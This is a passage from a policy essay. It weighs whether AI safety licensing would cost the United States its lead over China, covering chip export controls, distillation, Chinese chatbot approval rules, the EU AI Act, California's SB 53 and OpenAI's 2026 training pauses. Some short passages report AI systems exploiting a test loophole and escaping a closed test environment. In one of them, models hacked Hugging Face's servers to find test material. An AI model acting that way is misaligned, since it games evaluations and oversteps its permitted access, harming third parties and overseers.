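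Sixteen million exchanges would be a tiny part of the text used in the first stage of training a large model. They could matter much more later, when developers teach the model to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for one such stage of its R1 model in 2025. In the same project, DeepSeek showed how well distillation works by training a smaller model in two ways and testing both versions on a mathematics contest. The version trained on R1's answers solved 73 per cent of the problems, compared with 47 per cent for the one trained by trial and error.

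But distillation can't explain all of China's progress. MiniMax accounted for most of the exchanges Anthropic counted, yet it didn't overtake the other two companies. A model trained on copied answers may also be weak wherever there were few answers to copy. The Decoder suggests in its headline that distillation is a reason for K3's poor hacking results, which would make sense if American safeguards had blocked the relevant answers. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 don't fit this explanation, because that model was closer to American models in hacking than in general ability.

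The follower effect grows stronger as Chinese laboratories copy more. But an American regulator could also require developers to detect mass copying, which might lengthen the American lead.

### The controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, along with the machines and expertise needed to make them. The purpose was to limit China's AI development, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that analysts who focus on the chip industry miss this. It notes that OpenAI needed about 25,000 chips to train GPT-4 and that experts expect training runs to need millions by 2030. If so, a shortage of chips should hurt China more each year.

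The original export rule covered chips with both high processing power and fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as the banned H100 but had connections less than half as fast. DeepSeek bought H800s legally and trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them. The United States had closed the loophole by the time V3 came out.

In October 2023 the department dropped the test of connection speed. Its main measure became total processing power, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. The limit was 4,800, with a further limit based on the size of the chip. The H100 scored

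989 × 16 = 15,824.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored

148 × 16 = 2,368.

The H20 was well under the limit and much slower than the H100 for training. But its memory was faster, and memory speed, which the regulators had not limited, often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model. In December 2024 they added limits on high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor.

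In January 2025, a week before Trump took office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule. Eighteen close allies could buy chips freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy almost none, and most of the rest would face national quotas. The rule was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. Critics, including Nvidia, said it would drive those countries to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

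Trump's policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. In July it agreed to allow them, and in August it arranged to take 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 per cent. A rule in January 2026 set conditions, including a cap on the number of chips sold to China relative to American sales. By then the Chinese government was discouraging purchases of American chips.

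As of late 2026, both governments restrict what Chinese developers can buy. Wang describes laboratories that have to "rent or smuggle" American chips while Beijing pushes them towards domestic ones. The United States still blocks sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Its controls on renting chips are weaker. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, as of May 2026 there was no cap on how much a customer could rent, even on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

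In November 2026, the press reported allegations that a company called Megaspeed had given Chinese companies access to advanced Nvidia chips, either through data centres in Malaysia or by smuggling chips into China. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang might hang on as CEO*, writes that the Malaysian arrangement would have been legal before 2025 but not since. He expects the affair to strengthen advocates of stricter controls and to end the influence of Nvidia's chief executive over AI policy. Congress or the Commerce Department would still have to make new rules to tighten the controls.

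### Evidence that the controls preserve the lead

The main evidence is how little compute China can make. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei would produce 1.5 million AI chips that year and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so the totals in H100-equivalents are 880,000 and 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or about 6 per cent using the estimates most favourable to Huawei. This ratio of about 25 to one is larger than Wang's seven to one because it covers only one year's production by two companies. Chinese developers also have older Nvidia chips and chips from other suppliers.

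Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that it will make its 2026 chips with memory from these sources:

| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

A third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, and most of that memory comes from a stockpile that Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China produced, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

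China's chips are also behind. Its leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the machines it would need to pack transistors as tightly as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, roughly half of TSMC's 224 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, when Huawei plans to start stacking circuits vertically. Wang thinks it will take at least another decade for Chinese chips to come close.

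Lifting the controls could change the balance quickly. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI's figures support this. An H200 is as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide more computing power than all the chips Huawei would make in three years at its current rate.

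Some Chinese developers have said that chips are their main problem. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been an obstacle but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026, eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that industry leaders were lowering expectations. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the best American laboratories within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, leaving little for research. These people had reasons to play down their progress, which might attract tighter controls, and to complain that controls hurt, since they wanted more chips.

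The experience of companies that switched to Chinese chips is more convincing evidence. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* found that using Huawei chips delayed DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek was still serving most of its users on Western hardware. Nvidia's better software is part of the reason. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep training on Western chips when they can get them.

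This evidence shows that the controls reduce China's compute, but it is harder to show how much they add to the American lead in models. Estimates of that lead have gone up and down since 2022 with no clear upward trend, although the controls became much stricter. The controls may have stopped the lead from shrinking, or they may be slow to take effect. Chinese companies bought large numbers of H800s and H20s while they could, and a data centre built with legal chips in 2023 can train models for years.

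### Evidence that they erode it

The controls gave Huawei a protected market. It made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make nearly twice as many in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* reports that Chinese buyers increasingly have to buy local products, and that Huawei compensates for its weak chips by linking large numbers of them. One of its systems connects 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable system connects 72. Linking more chips uses more electricity, but China has plenty. By Wang's figures, China has added almost 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the United States.

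Huawei is also more competitive at running models than at training them. Its best 2026 chip calculates at less than a sixth of the speed of Nvidia's B300. But Epoch AI assumes it costs about half as much and has half the memory speed, so a buyer gets about the same memory speed per dollar. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

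DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips will be a harder test. If DeepSeek trains a leading model on it, that will show that Chinese chips are good enough for frontier work. But few companies could get that many, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 chips of that type in 2026, and the cluster would use about half of them.

The chip shortage may have made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek's engineers rewrote low-level software to work around the H800's slow connections, and reported that V3's main training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. Americans can also use efficient methods once someone publishes them, and a laboratory with seven times the chips can apply them on a larger scale.

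Smuggling weakens the controls even if Chinese technology doesn't improve. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s, they would have had more computing power than the Horinger site has now. But they would be a small part of the millions of chips that Chinese companies would presumably have bought if they could.

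American companies have lost sales. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion in the spring of 2025 for H20 chips it could no longer sell, and in October its chief executive said its share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He has argued that the United States is better off if Chinese developers depend on Nvidia's software. On this view, each laboratory that switches to Huawei's software helps improve that software for the next one. That is a reasonable long-term worry, but Beijing is promoting domestic chips, so Chinese customers might not return even if Washington allowed the sales. The lost revenue also matters less while other buyers want more chips than Nvidia can supply.

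In a 2024 staff report for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Matteo Crosignani and colleagues compared the shares and finances of American suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls with those of similar companies. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5 per cent more than expected in the weeks after an announcement, a loss of about $130 billion in total market value, or $857 million for the average company. Their profits, employment and bank loans also fell. They dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and showed no sign of replacing lost customers with others at home or in friendly countries.

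The study shows that export controls are expensive for the companies that lose customers. Those companies had less money for research, which could hurt American technology in the long run. But Crosignani and colleagues looked at suppliers in many industries and did not measure how much the controls slowed China. A government could accept a loss of $130 billion if it thought the lead in AI was worth more. The study is also of limited use for judging the effect on AI chips since 2023, because demand has been so strong that Nvidia grew enormously while losing the Chinese market.

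China can also retaliate against the controls. SemiAnalysis cites the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of essential materials. A president may therefore loosen the controls in exchange for something unrelated to AI.

### What happened to American satellite makers

Opponents of chip controls often cite earlier export controls on satellites. In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed, and investigators later accused American companies of helping China improve its rockets while studying the cause of the crash. Congress responded by classifying commercial satellites as weapons. From March 1999, a company needed State Department approval to export one or discuss its technical details with a foreign customer.

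The American share of world revenue from making satellites fell from over 60 per cent in the late 1990s to about 40 per cent within a decade. The French company Alcatel and its successor advertised satellites with no controlled American parts, so customers could launch them on cheap Chinese rockets. China developed its own communications satellites and sold them to Nigeria and Venezuela. Critics of the export rule concluded that Congress had given away an industry to protect technology that foreigners could already buy elsewhere.

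But the telecommunications boom also ended in 2000 and orders for large satellites collapsed, so each contract had a large effect on market shares. European manufacturers had merged into stronger companies with government support. In a survey that the Air Force and the Commerce Department published in 2007, American space companies blamed the export rules for losing them about $600 million of foreign sales a year between 2003 and 2006. World sales of satellites were then roughly $10 billion a year, so a loss of 20 percentage points was worth about $2 billion. By the companies' own account, the rules therefore explain less than a third of the decline. The companies may have underestimated the loss, because customers who wanted to avoid American rules might never have asked them for an offer, but they also had an interest in blaming the rules.

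Congress partly reversed the policy in 2012, and most commercial satellites returned to lighter controls two years later, but the ban on launching them from China stayed. The damage to the industry did not last, since the United States now builds far more satellites than any other country, mostly because SpaceX makes thousands for its own internet service.

The satellite rule cost American companies sales, but European companies gained much more than Chinese ones. Customers could turn to Europe because European governments had not adopted the same rule. Chips are different because the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking machines, have adopted their own controls, and American rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. No European company sells an alternative to Nvidia's best chips. Huawei is the supplier most likely to gain, but it can't yet meet demand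 in China.

### What the controls mean for safety rules

If compute decides who leads, a decision about chip exports can matter far more than a safety rule. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb was that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years. Suppose that sales of H200s doubled China's compute. The American advantage would then halve, which by the same rule would cost

log₁₀(2) × 12 to 24 months = 3.6 to 7.2 months.

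He estimated that a package of testing, audits and chip tracking would cause a delay of three to six days. A government that allowed the sales but rejected the audits out of fear of China would avoid that short delay but give up months of its lead. Conversely, if tighter enforcement halved China's compute, the United States could adopt a licensing scheme that slowed it by four months and still come out roughly level or ahead. This is the logic behind Amodei's plan to use export controls to make up for the time lost to caution.

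The rule of thumb is rough. Applied to Wang's ratio of seven to one, it predicts a lead of 10 to 20 months, but the broader tests show six to nine. Copying, Chinese efficiency or rented chips could explain the difference. An extra month of lead probably takes more additional compute than the rule implies. It also takes time to install chips and train models on them, so lawmakers who slowed American developers next year could not rely on export controls tightened the same year to offset the delay.

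The plan also has a political weakness, because a licensing law might last for decades, while the government reversed its policy on the H20 chip within three months. If Congress passed strict safety rules because it expected the controls to hold China back, a later president could allow the chips to be sold and leave the rules in place. Congress could write the controls into the same law, but that would make it harder to offer to ease them in exchange for a joint slowdown with China.

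Sacks's argument is stronger if the controls fail. China might learn to make enough good chips, or get them through smuggling and rental. With ample electricity and many researchers, it could then keep up a fast pace without American help. If the controls had made Huawei stronger, the United States would have less room for caution than if it had never imposed them.

But weak export controls alone would not make American caution dangerous if the follower effect were still strong. The United States would lose most by regulating alone if China had plenty of compute and did enough original research that it didn't need to copy. In late 2026 China is still far from having enough compute, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this shortage will last until at least 2030. There is too little evidence on copying to tell how close China is to doing without it.

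Nuclear-style regulation might also make the controls work better. An inspector who checks which models a data centre is used to train could also check who is renting it, which would make it harder for Chinese developers to rent American chips unnoticed.

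## What AI rules and pauses have done so far

Since August 2023, companies have needed the Chinese government's clearance for every chatbot they offer to the Chinese public, and California's law on frontier models has been in force since January 2026. These rules are more direct evidence about AI than the rules for reactors or drugs. They help test whether rules slow developers down (premise 3), and China's also give some idea of whether Beijing would accept a slower pace (premise 4). But neither China nor California requires a company to get a licence before training a model.

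### What a Chinese company must do before launching a chatbot

Carr (2026), in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI*, describes how China added its rules in stages. Rules on recommendation algorithms came in 2022, rules on synthetic text, images and audio in January 2023, and rules on generative AI that August. A company that wants to launch a chatbot in mainland China now goes through roughly these steps:

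1. It files its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Communist Party's internet regulator, explaining what the algorithm does and how it works.
2. It tests its training data and the model's answers against a government standard, and writes up the results as a security assessment.
3. It sends the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, together with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its instructions for the people who label data. Officials try the model themselves before the file goes to Beijing for a decision.
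4. After approval it displays the filing number in the product. Since September 2025 it must also label what the model produces, with a notice that users can see and a hidden tag in the file.

The government published the standard for the second step in early 2024, and a national standard with similar requirements replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 version set these pass marks:

| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
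|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96 per cent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 per cent of the data | 98 per cent acceptable |
| Answers to questions about 31 kinds of risk | 1,000 questions | 90 per cent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5 per cent refused |

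The 31 risks start with threats to the socialist system and also include discrimination, breaches of business secrecy, privacy violations and unreliable answers. The last test is meant to stop companies from passing by making their chatbots refuse anything to do with Chinese politics or history.

These tests have little to do with catastrophe. A model that gave an unacceptable answer one time in ten would pass the third test. That rate may be tolerable for rude or politically awkward remarks, but it would be absurd for instructions on making a pathogen. The 2024 standard advises caution about models that can deceive people or copy themselves, but it sets no test for either. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in its closed test environment during a cybersecurity exercise, and a test of answers would not catch that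 behavior.

### What the Chinese rules cost in time

Baidu showed its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when regulators granted the first approvals. For most of those five and a half months, officials were still writing the rules. Chinese law firms that prepare approval filings now usually tell clients to allow three to six months. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had approved 302 services, 238 of them that year. An app built on an approved model needs only a local registration, which is quicker.

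Politics can make the process much longer. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that, because of the trade dispute with the United States, the CAC was holding up the AI features Apple had developed with Alibaba for Chinese iPhones.

The Chinese rules cover only services for the public in mainland China. While its chatbot waits for approval, a company can train the next model, use its newest model internally to speed up research, sell to customers abroad and put the model online for anyone to download. DeepSeek released R1 for download on the day it announced it. The wait therefore delays sales at home but barely affects research. Sacks would have good reason to complain if every American model had to wait three to six months, but that would be a much broader rule than China's.

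The government chose to leave this gap. Its April 2023 draft also covered research and development, made companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data and gave them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version, published that July, exempted research, required companies only to take "effective measures" to improve the data and dropped the three-month deadline. Officials apparently accepted that the draft would slow Chinese AI too much.

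Enforcement also concentrates on content. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of illegal content. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter from the American think tank SCSP (2026), says developers worry more about politically sensitive output, which could cost them future business, than about what their models may one day be able to do. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for severe risks but doesn't publish the results.

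### How Chinese developers have done under these rules

Chinese companies have kept up well. Thorbecke puts the number of large language models in China at nearly 1,000. On the broader tests, the best Chinese models are six to nine months behind the American ones, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* estimates the gap at only two to three months, down from 12 to 14. So a country can require approval before launch and still have developers close to the frontier, which counts against the strong claim that any binding rule on frontier AI would hand leadership to a rival.

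It counts for much less against the weak version, because nobody knows how close Chinese companies would be to American ones without the rules. They have had American research to learn from, and American chatbots such as ChatGPT don't compete with them at home. Most importantly, China has never required a licence for training or internal use, the kind of rule that would slow research most.

Thorbecke thinks China's "burdensome regulations" have removed Washington's excuse for inaction, and Carr argues that much of what American AI leaders are asking for already exists in China. Carr concedes that the Chinese assessments differ from the embedded evaluators Amodei wants, but says they perform some of the same functions. That comparison is generous, because an official who checks whether a chatbot refuses questions about party leaders learns almost nothing about whether it could escape human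 control.

China's main document on that danger is its AI Safety Governance Framework, and version 3.0 came out in September 2026. It covers loss of control and the misuse of biological, chemical and nuclear technology, and proposes continual testing and ways to intervene in an emergency. It also warns that AI has a "self-accelerating trend". But the framework is guidance, and according to Carr, a Carnegie Endowment analysis from almost a year before version 3.0 described it as a way to advance frontier safety without heavy-handed intervention.

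Binding rules may follow. In November 2026 Chinese officials announced legislation on data, computing power and important uses of AI, along with safety standards covering systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) notes that the reports gave no timetable. There is reason to doubt that the rules will come quickly. The Chinese technology site IT Home reported that the national planning agency had already promised in July to speed up the AI law, at a press conference where the agency also praised the very large models that DeepSeek and Moonshot had released. The State Council had also put an AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 without producing one.

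China has moved faster on technical standards. An industry ministry official said in August that the country had drawn up nearly 200 important ones, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). If the new standards put binding conditions on development, they would be the first Chinese rules to govern the work that determines who has the best models, and much better evidence about premise 4 than Chinese leaders' statements.

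### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in the West. Since August 2025, anyone who offers a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the law presumes it poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

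The developer does not need approval to release the model, though a code of practice asks for a written safety report by the time of release. Most of the large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue and, in a serious case, require the developer to withdraw a model. Models that were already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

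Parts of the system have run late. The code of practice was due on 2 May 2025 but came out ten weeks later, three weeks before the duties it was supposed to explain took effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. Companies therefore had to prepare for requirements that kept changing, as reactor builders once did, although none had money tied up in a half-built plant. Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, signed an open letter in July 2025 asking for a two-year delay to much of the law, and signed the code later that month.

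There is clear evidence that companies have brought products to Europe late:

| Product | United States | European Union | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Nearly 3 months |

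The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied to none of these launches. The Irish privacy regulator had held up Google and Meta, and Apple blamed a competition law. Meta has also kept some image-processing models out of Europe, complaining that European regulation is unpredictable. The delays hurt European customers, but the companies had already built the products and were selling them elsewhere. The delays therefore did not set the United States back in building the best models, though they did set Europe back in how widely AI is used, which is another way to measure leadership.

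Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in April 2023 over privacy. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian programmers with others in Europe and found that the Italians' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered as people used ordinary software to get around the block. Because users could evade the ban, its effects are a poor guide to those of a licence that applies to the developer.

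### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires safety plans and incident reports but no approval. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Every three months they must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The fine is at most $1 million for each violation, less than 0.2% of such a developer's revenue.

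New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but allows only 72 hours for incident reports, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53 and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The law takes effect in January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of its effects.

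SB 53 has not visibly slowed any AI developer. OpenAI's best model was GPT-5.2 when the law took effect, and by July it was GPT-5.6 Sol. Version numbers are partly marketing, but OpenAI did release new models in between. The most abrupt withdrawal of American models in 2026 came in June, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to disable two of its models.

The law also didn't prevent the worst incident of the summer. In July, two OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke out of their closed environment, inferred that the company Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers to look for it. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. A law that costs developers so little may not change much of what they do.

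### What compliance costs

The best-known European estimate comes from a study for the Commission by Renda, Arroyo, Fanni and colleagues (2021). They estimated that a company with one high-risk AI system, costing €170,000 to develop, would spend about €29,000 a year on compliance. That is 17 per cent of the development cost, and it applies only to high-risk systems at companies that did none of the required work already. Opponents of the law quoted the percentage as though it applied to all AI spending.

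The same kind of expense takes up a much smaller share of a frontier developer's budget, because much of it doesn't grow with the size of the model. If a developer employed 100 people at $500,000 a year each to write safety reports and deal with auditors, it would spend $50 million a year. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, so the compliance staff would have added about 1 per cent to that. A start-up with $20 million a year to spend could not afford them, which is why SB 53's revenue threshold matters.

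Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, also estimated about 1 per cent for disclosure and testing laws. The agreement is weak evidence, since both figures rest on guesses about staff and no developer has published its actual costs. But even if both were wrong by a factor of ten, the American lead would last for years.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its work for safety reasons. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, Axios reported. In a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes made before work resumed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access,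 and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Three days into the second pause, Sam Altman told the United Nations Security Council that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026) thinks this undercuts the industry's usual claim that it is trapped in a race (*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). It at least shows that a leading company will accept a short delay for a strong enough reason.

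The pauses did not visibly hurt OpenAI's position. In mid-November the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in the world, behind a model from Anthropic and ahead of one from Google, with every Chinese model lower down. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of Astra's training came before the pauses, or whether the model would have ranked first without them.

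The two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for that long, the company would have lost about a tenth of an eight-month lead. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because the August pause covered only some of the training and researchers could keep analysing results and planning experiments. That fits Lifland's estimate that delaying a training run sets a company back very little while other research continues. Anthropic and Google could also keep working, so the American lead over China may not have changed.

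A few weeks' pause at one company can show very little about permanent licensing. OpenAI decided when to stop and what conditions to meet before restarting, without having to persuade a regulator. Its staff, chips and investors stayed where they were. Under a licensing law, investors would expect every later model to take longer, some researchers might move abroad, and requirements could change after a company had designed a training run around them. Twenty-five days is too short for any of this to happen. On the other hand, a sudden halt leaves expensive chips idle, whereas a company could plan around a scheduled review. Estimates based on the pauses may therefore overstate the cost of a day's delay and leave out most of the costs that ended reactor orders.

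### Would China slow down too?

In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears the same argument from people in AI: America must slow down, it can't unless China does, and China won't. He adds that many of them begin by admitting they are no experts on China.

Chinese officials' statements in September 2026 mostly support the view that China would not slow down if America did. When Amodei called for a slower pace, China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "fearmongering", and SCSP reports that state media called it a "Cold War playbook". *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) describes Beijing's attitude as telling the Americans to slow down if their own systems frighten them, while China carries on. The government's AI+ programme aims for more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2030.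 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, suggested that Chinese developers might have to speed up before they could "feel the risks" that worry American developers.

Some of the people building Chinese models think the same way. Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek, wrote in a post that if he slacked off, other companies' models would still put him out of a job. According to Zhang (2026) in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he also doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His reasoning is much like that of some Americans who distrust Beijing.

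But the appeal Chinese officials were rejecting came from American companies, and the American government had rejected it too. Trump wrote before meeting Xi Jinping that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Washington has never offered to slow down if China does, so nobody has seen how Beijing would respond. China also has its own reasons for caution. Its leaders worry a great deal about losing control of information and public order, and The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers describe.

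### The incident channel

On 20 September Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts thought this might cover AI-enabled cyberattacks and serious model failures, according to nuclear-news' *US proposes AI alert system with China* (2026). In Washington that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such alerts and to hold a regular dialogue on what the White House now calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw the new working groups as a useful way to keep disputes from escalating.

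The channel does not require either country to slow down. As Thorbecke points out, it is also used only after something has gone wrong. A government can also choose not to answer, as China's military did when the Pentagon called on a crisis line during the 2023 spy-balloon crisis. Thorbecke would prefer that companies and researchers exchange information directly. Still, Amodei argued in 2025 that only very strong evidence of danger could persuade both governments to hold back, and reports of each other's accidents might eventually provide some.

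### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading American companies signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and give the results to a committee of each company's board. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to oversee it. The accord states that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

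The White House's accord with major AI developers has no penalties and does not limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also classes it as self-regulation. OpenAI signed the accord during the company's second pause, which went well beyond what the accord requires.

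No Chinese company signed the accord, and the American companies did not promise to hold anything back, so Beijing has no restraint to match. The accord could matter later if Congress made the audits compulsory, because Chinese officials would then at least know what their American counterparts could check.

### "Joint guardrails"

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said both wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. But Trump also warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

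China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Both governments would normally have something to announce after agreeing to restrain a technology, so the brief Chinese account suggests that Trump and Xi settled few details. Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the military part of the agreement would work. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had likewise agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, without setting up a way to check compliance.

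Even if both countries keep the military promise, it has little effect on the race, because a country can keep humans in charge of its weapons and still train larger models as fast as it likes.

### The essay in *Qiushi*

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The essay said that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, jacquesthibs reports.

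The warning is one sentence in a long essay about global governance. It ends a paragraph on cross-border dangers, after faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The essay then discusses unequal access to AI and unnamed countries that impose round after round of export controls, which it blames for the lack of trust between the great powers. Some readers take the warning as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It could also be read as an argument against chip controls, since a danger to everyone calls for cooperation and the controls hinder it.

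The essay never calls for slower development. A follow-up on the journal's website on 27 November called for "red lines" that nobody may cross, but also said that industry should have room to experiment and that each country should have the right to choose its own rules. It proposed starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. In July, another article on the site had said that Europe's strict regulation was bad for innovation, as Sacks also says. Chinese developers show no sign of holding back either. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

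The evidence favours premise 4 for now, at least on willingness. Slower progress at the American frontier might still slow China through the follower effect, whatever Beijing wanted. If the two governments negotiated a joint slowdown, China would probably ask for American chips in return. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the United States tightened the controls again just before the Shenzhen meeting. Granting China's request would weaken the controls that Amodei's plan relies on.

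## Where the comparison with nuclear power breaks down

Scholl's comparison works only if licensing would affect AI developers roughly as it affected utilities. But a utility can sell electricity from a reactor for decades, while a frontier model is software that may be out of date within a year. Some of the differences make licensing look less harmful for AI than it was for reactors, but others make it look more harmful, mainly because the American lead in AI is so short.

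### Delay

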